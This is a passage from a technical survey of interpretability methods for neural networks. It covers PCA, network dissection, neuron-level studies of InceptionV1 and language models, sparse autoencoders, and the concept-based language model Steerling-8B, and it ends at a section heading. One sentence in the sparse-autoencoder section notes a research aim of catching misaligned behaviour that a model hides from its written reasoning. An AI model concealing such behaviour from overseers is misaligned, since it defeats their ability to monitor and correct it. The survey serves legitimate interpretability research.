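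Dey and colleagues also removed directions one after another, starting with those of highest variance. In most layers, removing components reduced AlexNet's accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons. The components therefore matter to the network's answers. However, removing 42 components from that layer erases 80% of its variance, far more than removing 42 neurons does, so some of the extra loss of accuracy is expected. Removing equal amounts of variance would be a fairer comparison.

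The two versions are compatible. In AlexNet, principal components can be easier to interpret than neurons, and ICA can still recover features that PCA misses. Dey and colleagues limit their advice to networks like AlexNet.

A different argument for PCA comes from the order in which a network learns. Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, trained ResNet-50 and tracked its final principal components back through training. Components with high variance were almost fully formed after one pass through the data, and some with low variance did not settle until the end. Neurons did not divide clearly into early and late. Chen and Bonner conclude that principal components are the natural basis for understanding visual representations. The results suggest that PCA is useful for describing how learning proceeds. But Lampinen and colleagues found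 that features learned early tend to receive more variance, so this order could arise even if every component mixed several concepts.

### How much variance the answer needs

PCA orders components by their variance, which can differ greatly from how much the network's answer depends on them. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in a ResNet-18 that classified 92.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. After each of the network's eight blocks of layers, they kept only the first few components and trained three simple classifiers on them. They then found the fewest components each classifier needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy at that block.

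In the second half of the network, those components held only 20% to 40% of the variance. From the sixth block on, two or three components were enough. Harley and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse, in which the activations of all images in a class gather near a single point.

The remaining 60% to 80% of the variance contributed little to the classifiers' accuracy, so a set of components that explains much of the variance doesn't necessarily account for most of a classifier's answer. The small number of components also makes them harder to name. If two or three components can separate most of ten classes, each must help to distinguish several classes, so a name such as "ship" is unlikely to fit any of the components.

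Components with low variance can still be important. In the first half of the network, one of the classifiers, a support vector machine, kept improving as Harley and colleagues added components far beyond the first hundred.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define completeness by accuracy instead of variance. They translate the concept values back into activations as well as possible, pass these through the network's own later layers, and compute

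η = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

Suppose a network classifies animals into 50 species with 90% accuracy, and chance accuracy is 2%. If it reaches 46% using only the concept values, the completeness is (46 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.5.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the first m principal components are the most complete set of m concepts, as measured by a squared-error version of this score. The proof holds only under conditions they call "extremely stringent". The later layers must preserve all distances between activation vectors, and the network must give exactly the right output for every example. The proof also treats each image as a single part and assumes that the translation back into activations is linear.

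Real networks do not preserve distances. PCA keeps the reconstruction error small within the layer, but later layers can amplify a small error enough to change the network's answer. Even the linear bird classifier fails to preserve distances, since its leading component mattered much less to the crow score than its share of the variance suggested.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what each direction represented. Their artificial images contained up to 15 shapes, five of which determined the correct answers. For each of five directions, participants saw the ten image parts closest to it and chose the shape those parts had in common. Eight people tested each method. On average, they identified 3.9 of the five shapes with PCA, 3.0 with a method that groups similar image parts, and all five with Yeh and colleagues' own method, which rewards completeness and coherent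 examples. PCA can therefore produce recognisable directions, at least when the concepts are a few distinct shapes.

### How to name a component and test the name

A component can have a stable name only if its direction is stable, so the following procedure checks the direction first and then tests the name.

1. Compute the component separately on two random halves of the data. If the two versions point in clearly different directions, apart from their sign, do not name the axis. The subspace it shares with neighbouring components may still be stable enough to name.
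2. Collect inputs from both ends of the component, from its middle range and from near zero. Liu and Han name the two ends of their components separately, because they may respond to unrelated patterns.
3. Write a short name, and ask people who have not seen these inputs to use it to predict the component's value on new ones. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* tests names on all kinds of inputs, because a name can fit the strongest activations and fail on the rest.
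4. Make pairs of inputs that differ in the named feature and as little else as possible. Revise the name if the component does not separate them.
5. Repeat the naming and testing with random directions, single neurons and independent components, without telling the annotators which is which. Without this comparison, one cannot claim that principal components are easier to name.
6. Change the component's value within its usual range, and check that the network's output changes as the name implies.

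Liu and Han's tests show how matched pairs of sentences can support or narrow a name. One component of GPT-2, named "gaming language", scored 21.5 on a sentence advising players not to fight before a dragon appears, but only 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. Another, named "scientific research / citation", responded strongly to "Smith, J., & Lee, K. (2021)" but weakly to a sentence that mentioned "Smith and Lee (2021)" in passing. "Reference-list format" might therefore be a more accurate name.

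A name is probably wrong if the examples at one end of the component share two features and the name mentions only one. In the study by Yeh and colleagues, all ten examples for one principal component contained the same two shapes. It is also a warning sign if a different method splits the component in two. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders* (2026), the tenth principal component of a network trained on particle detector data combined clean and auxiliary detector activity, which a sparse autoencoder represented separately. If leaving out a few extreme inputs greatly changes a component, its name may describe only those inputs.

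Changing a component's value can also expose a wrong name. Suppose somebody gives the name "black wing" to the bird classifier's leading component, (1, 1)/√2. A photograph differs from the average by 3 in wing and 1 in beak. Setting the component to its average value changes these differences to 1 and −1, so both wing and beak fall by 2. The crow score weights wing by 2 and beak by −1, so lowering wing alone by 2 would reduce the score by 4. The actual reduction is only 2, because lowering beak by 2 raises the score by 2.

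## Naming the units of an ordinary convolutional network after training

One can keep the axes that training produced and look for channels that already match a concept, instead of computing new axes for a layer. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, automated this search for convolutional networks. Their method, network dissection, measures how well each channel outlines each concept in a long list and names the channel after the best match.

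### Matching channels to labelled regions

Network dissection needs images in which people have marked where each concept appears. Zhou and colleagues merged five existing collections into one with 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

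1. Run every image through the network and record each channel's map.
2. For each channel, find the activation that only 0.5% of its values exceed, counting every position in every image. With 1,000 images and maps of 13 by 13 positions, a channel has 169,000 values, and 845 of them exceed this threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold.
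4. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled regions for every concept, and give the channel the name of the concept with the highest score.

The score is the intersection over union,

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|,

where M is the set of marked pixels in an image and L is the set of pixels labelled with the concept. The sums run over all images that have labels of the same type, such as objects or textures.

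Suppose a channel marks 500 pixels in one photograph, a wing covers 400, and the two regions share 300. Their union has 500 + 400 − 300 = 600 pixels, so the IoU for this photograph is 0.5. In a second photograph, the channel marks 100 pixels of sky and misses a wing of 300 pixels. This adds nothing to the intersection and 400 pixels to the union. Over both photographs, the channel's score for "wing" is 300/1,000 = 0.3.

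Zhou and colleagues call a channel a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because each channel marks so few pixels. If a channel marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the highest possible score is 0.1, and marking pixels at random would give about 0.005. Even so, at a score of 0.04, only 42% of the marked pixels would lie on the concept. The best detectors for buses and airplanes scored above 0.25.

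To check the names, Zhou and colleagues asked people to describe the units of AlexNet from the image patches that activated them most. Other raters accepted a description as valid for 194 of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer. Raters then judged human and automatic names for these units without knowing which was which. They approved 91% of the human names and 71% of the automatic ones. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%. Some automatic names were too specific, such as "crosswalk" for a unit that people described as "horizontal lines". The method can name only the concepts on its list, so it gives a unit that responds to any other concept a wrong name or none.

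This kind of check can miss names that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example in which a unit responds to two dogs and a cat but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Raters who see only the three images that activate the unit would approve "animal" as readily as "pet". The IoU distinguishes the two names because it is 1 for "pet" and 3/6 = 0.5 for "animal".

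Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a concept's correct labels, or by adding wrong ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including the IoU and the ordinary correlation. The AUC, which Chen and colleagues used to measure the purity of whitened axes, failed. Suppose a unit ranks all ten pictures of a concept above 990 others. Deleting half the labels lowers the AUC only from 1 to about 0.997, but it lowers the IoU for the unit's ten strongest pictures from 1 to 0.5. The "top-and-random" correlation, one of the three measures Bai and Ma used for CRATE, also failed.

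### Rotating AlexNet's axes

With 1,197 concepts on the list, some channels might match one by luck. The usual assumption at the time was that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. If so, rotating a layer's axes should change which concepts have detectors but not how many do.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a network trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. They rotated its 256 channels with a random orthogonal matrix Q and repeated the dissection. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the amount of rotation. They also repeated the full rotation ten times in networks trained on other images, and the number fell there too.

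Each rotated channel mixes all 256 original ones, with a typical weight of 1/16, so if a single channel detects airplanes, its signal makes up only a small part of any rotated channel. The rotation loses no information, because Qᵀ can undo it. Zhou and colleagues also took a version of AlexNet that classifies 365 kinds of place and retrained its final layers on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it.

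Training therefore favours the original axes, probably because ReLU creates a privileged basis, even though the later layers could work equally well with other axes. However, the experiment compares channels only with random directions, so it doesn't show that channels are the easiest directions to name. In AlexNet, Dey and colleagues found that people could follow principal components more reliably than single neurons.

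The strength of this preference depends on how the network is trained. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that normalisation makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. Concept whitening replaces the batch normalisation layer and then sets the rotation.

### The mixed neurons of InceptionV1

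The dissections included GoogLeNet, a 2014 network also known as InceptionV1. In a late layer called 4e, one channel responded to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. It is fairly easy to guess what the two things have in common in each case. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described harder cases in the same network. The best known is neuron 55 in layer 4e, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

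They also described a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this as a sign that the network was saving space. Cars and dogs seldom activate the same neurons at once, so later layers could still tell them apart. Elhage and colleagues then showed in toy networks that training can produce this sharing of neurons, known as superposition. If superposition was common, naming single neurons was the wrong approach. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find the underlying features.

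Researchers had already found neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 that detect curves at different angles, but some angles were missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. The additional detectors show that useful features can lie along directions that match no single neuron. The splits are weaker evidence that the neurons had combined unrelated things, because an autoencoder with enough features can also divide a broad but coherent neuron into narrower parts.

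### A new account of the same neurons

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that both famous examples were mistakes. According to the essay, no later neuron uses the supposed mixture of car and dog signals, so the network was not storing a car signal there. The essay also argues that InceptionV1's last layer was hard to interpret because its architecture made deep layers train badly and the tools for viewing neurons were weak. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to between 99% and 100%.

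Calling a neuron "easy to interpret" is a judgement about what a person can see, unlike a score against labelled regions. The Chinese news report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes the improved tools. Researchers often study a neuron by generating a picture that activates it as strongly as possible. Because InceptionV1's training images contain so many cats and dogs, these pictures tended to include whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team constrained the process to follow the activations that real images produce, and looked at what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it.

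Seen this way, neuron 55 appears to detect V-shaped outlines, such as a fox's face, a flame or the front of a car, while round shapes suppress it. The "dog" neurons in the circuit seem to detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. These explanations are plausible, but a broad enough name can always fit a mixed set of pictures, just as "animal" fits every picture of a pet. The label "V-shaped outline" still needs the test that Oikarinen and colleagues recommend, which includes checking whether some V-shaped objects fail to activate the neuron.

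Cammarata proposes that neurons grow through "recursive generalization", extending step by step to things related to those they already detect. In a language model, for example, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" and would seem unrelated to it without the intermediate step. Zhou and colleagues had observed something similar in AlexNet, where two units detected roads before detecting cars and airplanes.

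The two accounts make different predictions about networks with too few neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. In smaller networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in larger ones separate neurons covered each kind. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect when they tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. Many more distinct concepts gained detectors, while accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more.

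In a more extreme test, according to 高, Cammarata reduced an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten were readable, and one "curves and rings" neuron replaced about ten detectors for curves at particular angles. This is only weak evidence against the superposition hypothesis, because an early layer is a poor place to look for superposition. In the toy networks, superposition appeared when features were rare, and curves appear in almost every photograph.

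### People's judgements of neurons and learned directions

The largest human study found that neurons are harder to recognise than other directions in a layer's activations. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) collected 16,835 responses from 481 people about two ordinary image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They compared 80 neurons in each network with directions found by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations A as ZDᵀ. The columns of D are the directions, and the entries of Z are the amounts of each. Neither matrix has negative entries.

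Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine for contrast, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Like the test by Dey and colleagues, this one has a correct answer. Participants chose correctly more often for the learned directions than for the neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

But the comparison favours the learned directions in one respect. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues used the 300 images that activated it most to find ten directions, then tested only the one that was most often the strongest. They therefore compared everything the neuron responded to with its most common component. A neuron with one real meaning could also score badly if people didn't recognise that meaning. For example, they might not notice that a fox and a flame share a V shape.

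Colin and colleagues measured how closely the directions line up with single neurons. For a direction d in a layer of p neurons, the score is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of its entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. With four neurons, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The directions in ResNet50 were less aligned with neurons than those in VGG16, which Colin and colleagues interpret as more superposition. A low score alone can't establish that, because a rotated layer without superposition would score low too.

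The results can be reconciled with Cammarata's if the improved architecture, which differs from both of these networks, really does align features with neurons. Showing that would require a similar test on the new network. There is also reason for caution about synthetic images, because Colin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on the original InceptionV1 in which people understood neurons better from real photographs.

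### Neurons in language models

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and what is regarded as a single thing. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which used an older model and weaker tools, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

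Some earlier work may have underestimated neurons because, as Arora and colleagues point out, it used the output of an MLP, after its neurons' activations had been mixed together and written to the residual stream. The activations themselves have a privileged basis, and using them made circuits about 100 times smaller on a test of whether a model matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. With a better way of choosing neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when every other neuron was set to its average activation.

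In November 2026, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream, not only what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model forget a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented related concepts.

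The 1% figure is compatible with older reports that neurons respond to many unrelated inputs. The neuron that adds "John" for both a Gospel and a password cracker is consistent by this measure because its output is the same in both cases, even though a name based on its inputs would look mixed.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons in place of trained tools. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The selected neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Names found after training can thus be good enough to act on.

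Critics have mainly questioned how general these results are. In Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single prediction may therefore involve far more neurons in a larger model, even though it uses a smaller share of them. This doesn't show that the individual neurons lack clear meanings.

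The Goodfire model is also a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks. In two other models of this kind, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens into groups by similarity alone, and the neurons looked almost as selective as with the model's own sorting. Much of the neurons' apparent clarity may therefore come from the sorting, although inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the Goodfire model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns a model must learn from the prompt, because interpretability is most needed where models behave unexpectedly.

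Some researchers accept parts of both positions. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, finding an MLP neuron with a clear meaning is weak evidence about whether single coordinates of the residual stream can be named.

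### Readable units without assigned names

The retrained InceptionV1 suggests that a designer can make units easier to name without choosing the names. There is further evidence from language models, where replacing the MLP's activation function with one that favours a few strong activations raised from 35% to 60% the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis. The change may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find.

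A more direct method is to limit the connections between neurons. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which most weights were zero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. They then removed every part that a given simple task didn't need. The small circuits that remained often contained neurons with recognisable meanings and connections a person could follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* classes this weight-sparse training as interpretability by design.

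Making the weights sparser makes a model less capable at a given size. The OpenAI researchers also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than current language models have. Like CRATE's sparsity term, forcing weights to zero doesn't determine which neuron will represent which concept, so someone still has to name the neurons after training.

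### Objections to probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who don't expect single units to have clear meanings use probes or sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful directions in the network's activations instead. Probes can detect information that the network never uses. On the bird photographs, they made about three times as many concept errors as the units of a concept bottleneck.

Meloux and colleagues compare both methods to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon because it didn't correct for the number of tests. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives, rather than abandoning the methods. For a probe, one alternative is that an untrained copy of the network would give the same result.

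Sparse autoencoders also only approximate the original activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was hard to see in published results, which gave the change in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss gets harder to reduce as it falls.

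Leo Gao, who works on sparse autoencoders, largely agreed but replied that reconstruction is only one measure of quality, and that another is whether people can explain when each feature is active. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, also accepted the criticism but noted that converting a loss into computing power is difficult in practice. Nanda expected autoencoders to be useful despite their errors.

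The features can also be unreliable. Arora and colleagues note that one concept may split into several features, or one feature may absorb part of another, which makes the features polysemantic again. 高 reports that in Cammarata's tests, autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. However, the human study by Colin and colleagues favours learned directions, though it used matrix factorisation partly because sparse autoencoders are less stable. They also describe an older language-model study in which one of the researchers rated 162 neurons and autoencoder features and found the features much more interpretable.

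*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long had decomposing whole networks as its main aim, now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. The reasons given include the need to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. These reasons concern urgency, and don't settle whether neurons or learned features are the better units.

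### FaCT, a sparse autoencoder inside the network

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) makes an autoencoder's features part of an image classifier's computation by forcing the network to use them. It places a sparse autoencoder between two layers and passes on only the reconstruction, so whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct cannot affect the answer. The autoencoder learns its concepts from the data without labels, and all classes share them, so a "wheel" concept, for instance, can contribute to any vehicle class.

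The other layers use an operation called B-cos, which multiplies an ordinary weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the input x and the weights w. With w of length one and the usual power of one, the output is

(w · x) |cos(w, x)|.

For w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. For this input, the operation is the same as applying the weights (0.6, 0). A stack of such layers can likewise be written as one set of weights that depends on the input. The score for a class is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. In one picture of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the score.

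An exact sum doesn't necessarily predict the effect of changing a concept. In the example, the second coordinate contributes 0 × 4 = 0, but setting it to zero changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. FaCT's contributions can fail the condition of agreement in the same way, because the weights change along with the concepts. However, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that these contributions measured the importance of concepts better than existing approximations.

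Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measured whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. For each image, they averaged the features of DINOv2, a separate vision model, giving more weight to the pixels that contributed most to the concept. They compared these averages between images and subtracted the similarity expected for a random concept. They report that FaCT's concepts were more consistent than those of earlier methods and that its accuracy on ImageNet remained competitive.

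Participants in FaCT's user study, which included control groups, found its concepts more interpretable than those of the methods it was compared with. This result supports the claim that people can recognise the concepts. The study also tested how showing the exact contributing pixels affects people's understanding. FaCT is built to use these concepts, but a person still has to name each one after training.

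### Names found afterwards and names built in

Naming units after training usually takes less work than building the names in. Network dissection requires no training, and the same labelled images can be used for every network. A concept bottleneck needs its own labels and training, and concept whitening requires an amount of work between the two. But when units are named after training, someone has to check the names again whenever the network changes.

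Names found after training may not survive retraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet from three new random starting points, they obtained similar numbers of detectors, but nothing ties a concept to the same channel in each run. Further training of a single network can also change what its units detect. After a network trained to recognise objects was trained to recognise places, only 139 of 256 units kept their names. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and another from dogs to horses. When a concept is built in, labels keep it in its assigned position, although leakage remains possible.

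Coverage is harder to compare, because counting named units doesn't measure how much of the answer they explain. People could describe 76% of the units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, whereas concept whitening typically names a handful of axes out of hundreds. Yet the unnamed quarter might matter more to some answers than the named units do. A bottleneck without unnamed inputs computes its whole answer from named units, but leakage can make this coverage misleading. Searching after training has the advantage that it can reveal concepts nobody thought to list, such as the objects that some units detect in networks trained only to recognise places.

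Naming units after training does not change the network's accuracy. Building the names in lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for the jointly trained bird network, but did not lower it for the x-ray network. The batch normalisation experiment shows that accuracy and readability can move in opposite directions even when nobody assigns names, so neither can be used to measure the other.

The strongest argument for building names into a network is that a person can then change a concept and expect a particular result. Network dissection measures only what activates a channel, so predicting what happens when somebody switches the channel off requires a separate experiment, like those that Shone and Dunlap ran on neurons. A concept bottleneck is designed for such changes, and in the x-ray network correcting two findings reduced the error by about a quarter. But some label-free bottlenecks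 became less accurate when given the true concepts, so built-in names need the same kind of experiment.

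## Building named concepts into a language model

A list of ten x-ray findings or 112 bird attributes would cover very little of what a language model writes about. Before training Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. Just before its output layer, the model splits its hidden state (the vector the transformer computes for one position in the text) into a sum of concept vectors. Some of these concepts had names before training began, and the rest had no assigned meaning.

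### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs built the library from text instead of a list that people had drawn up. It sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and computer code, and cut them into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small-3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote about 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. For example, a chunk about the odds of finding a rare creature in a Pokémon game received tags such as "video-games", "shiny-mechanics" and "random-generation".

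This produced 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted them by meaning into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" could be in the same group. Mistral-Small scored how well the tags in each group matched, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 groups with low scores. Mistral-Small then wrote a short name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group, and finally groups that meant nearly the same thing were merged. The final list has 33,732 entries, including about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the list.

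Labelling the whole training collection, about 11 billion chunks, required a smaller and faster model, so Guide Labs trained an annotator on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks. The labels for each chunk were the concepts behind its tags. These labels can only show that a concept is present. If a concept has no label, it may be absent, or Mistral-Small may have overlooked it.

To check the labels, a judge model rated how clearly each one applied to its chunk, on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central), where 2 meant a weak or tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. The original tags averaged 3.62, the library's concepts 3.50 and the annotator's labels 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's labels, so its training labels were, on average, slightly less than moderately present in the text. The judge was Mistral-Small, which had also written the tags and names. People who rated small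 samples of the tags and library concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher, which is some reassurance that the judge's scores were not inflated.

### Whether people recognise the names

A language model can write a fluent name for a meaningless group of texts. To test for this, Guide Labs listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with a given label, using the ratio

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w).

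If "striker" made up 0.2% of the words in chunks labelled "football" and 0.004% of all words, its lift would be 50.

Nine annotators named 100 concepts from these word lists alone. In 55% of their 303 responses, they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent or noisy. Eight annotators then rated how well several possible names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing each name's source.

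| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The library | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The names in the library are therefore at least as good as the ones people wrote, though the comparison slightly favours the library because Mistral-Small was given 50 to 100 tags for each concept, while the annotators had only the word lists. A larger limitation is that the words came from labelled text, not from Steerling-8B. The study supports the names as descriptions of groups of texts, but it can't show that the model's activation for "football" is high in texts about football.

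### Splitting a token's score

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, unlike most language models, which predict one token after another. Training hides a random share of the tokens, and the model learns to fill them in. It generates text in blocks of 64 hidden tokens, and in each block it first fills in the token it is most confident about. Because the model was trained on text with many hidden tokens, hiding a word in the prompt is also a valid way to test that word's effect. The concept module doesn't depend on diffusion, and Guide Labs also built it into models that predict the next token.

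An ordinary language model multiplies the hidden state h by a vector of weights W for each possible token to get that token's score. In Steerling-8B, a module first predicts an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 for every known concept, meaning one from the library. It also predicts an activation uⱼ for each of 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. Every concept has a learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, of the same length as h. The module computes

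k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ,  û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ,  ε = h − k̂ − û,

and passes the sum k̂ + û + ε to the output layer. The residual ε is whatever the concepts fail to account for. In the finished model, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones contribute at each position.

In this invented example, h = (2.5, 1) and the token "goal" has the weights W = (2, −1), so its score is 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. Two known concepts and one unknown concept are active.

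| Part | Activation × vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| "Football" | 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| "News reporting" | 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.4) | −0.4 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Total | (2.5, 1) | 4.0 |

Setting "football" to zero lowers the score by exactly 3.6, and also setting "news reporting" to zero then raises it by 0.4. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* points out that the effects of two changes to an ordinary network may not add up this way. The residual has to keep its original value during such an edit, because if the module recalculated it, the new residual would cancel out the change and the score would stay at 4.

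The sum is exact whatever the concepts are called. Because ε is defined as the remainder, the output layer receives the same h it would receive without the module. If someone renamed "football" as "gardening", or replaced its vector with a random one, the contributions would still add up to 4.

The split is not unique either. Each concept has its own activation, so nobody has to search for it. Guide Labs argues that the module also avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector, but 134,928 vectors can't all be at right angles in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so some of them must overlap. For instance, the vector (1, 1) could represent one concept that lies in that direction or two concepts along the axes. Only training can make one of these splits more meaningful than the other.

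### Four losses and true labels

The first loss is the usual one for predicting hidden tokens. It keeps the model fluent but does nothing to fix the names.

The concept loss compares the known activations with the annotator's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, without specifying which tokens express the concept, so training combines the activations at the chunk's hidden tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

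P = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ).

For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this gives P = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93. If the concept is present, the loss is −ln P, or 0.07. If the last activation were also 0.1, the probability would be 0.35 and the loss 1.04. One token with a high activation is therefore enough to make the loss small. The loss treats unlabeled concepts as absent, even though the annotator may have missed some.

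The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the labelled ones leave over. If k̂* is the sum of the known vectors when every activation equals its true label, the loss is

‖û − (h − k̂*)‖².

In the example, suppose the chunk has both labels, "football" and "news reporting". Then k̂* = (2, 1) and the target for û is (0.5, 0). The actual û is (0.5, 0.5), so the loss is 0.25.

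The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û to discourage the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. Like whitening, it removes only linear relationships. Training also deletes the residual at random, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so the model learns not to rely on it.

An earlier version of the module, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual and passed only k̂ + û to the output layer. Guide Labs later compared the two versions in models of 1.5 billion parameters. The models chose the right ending for a short passage about 36% of the time with the residual and 31% without it. The final model therefore kept the unnamed residual.

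Early in training, an output layer that learned from the predicted concepts would be learning mostly from noise. Joint training of any kind also risks leakage. Training therefore starts by giving the output layer k̂*, which is computed from the labels, instead of k̂. This technique, called teacher forcing, resembles the independent scheme for concept bottlenecks.

The share of true labels fell from 100% to 50% over the first half of the main training run. It reached zero in a shorter second phase, because a model in use has no labels. In a smaller test model, lowering the share to zero during the main run left benchmark scores unchanged, but the match between names and vectors stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of rising to 3.7. True labels therefore help tie the names to the vectors, but leakage becomes possible again once the output layer learns only from predictions.

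### How much of the output the concepts explain

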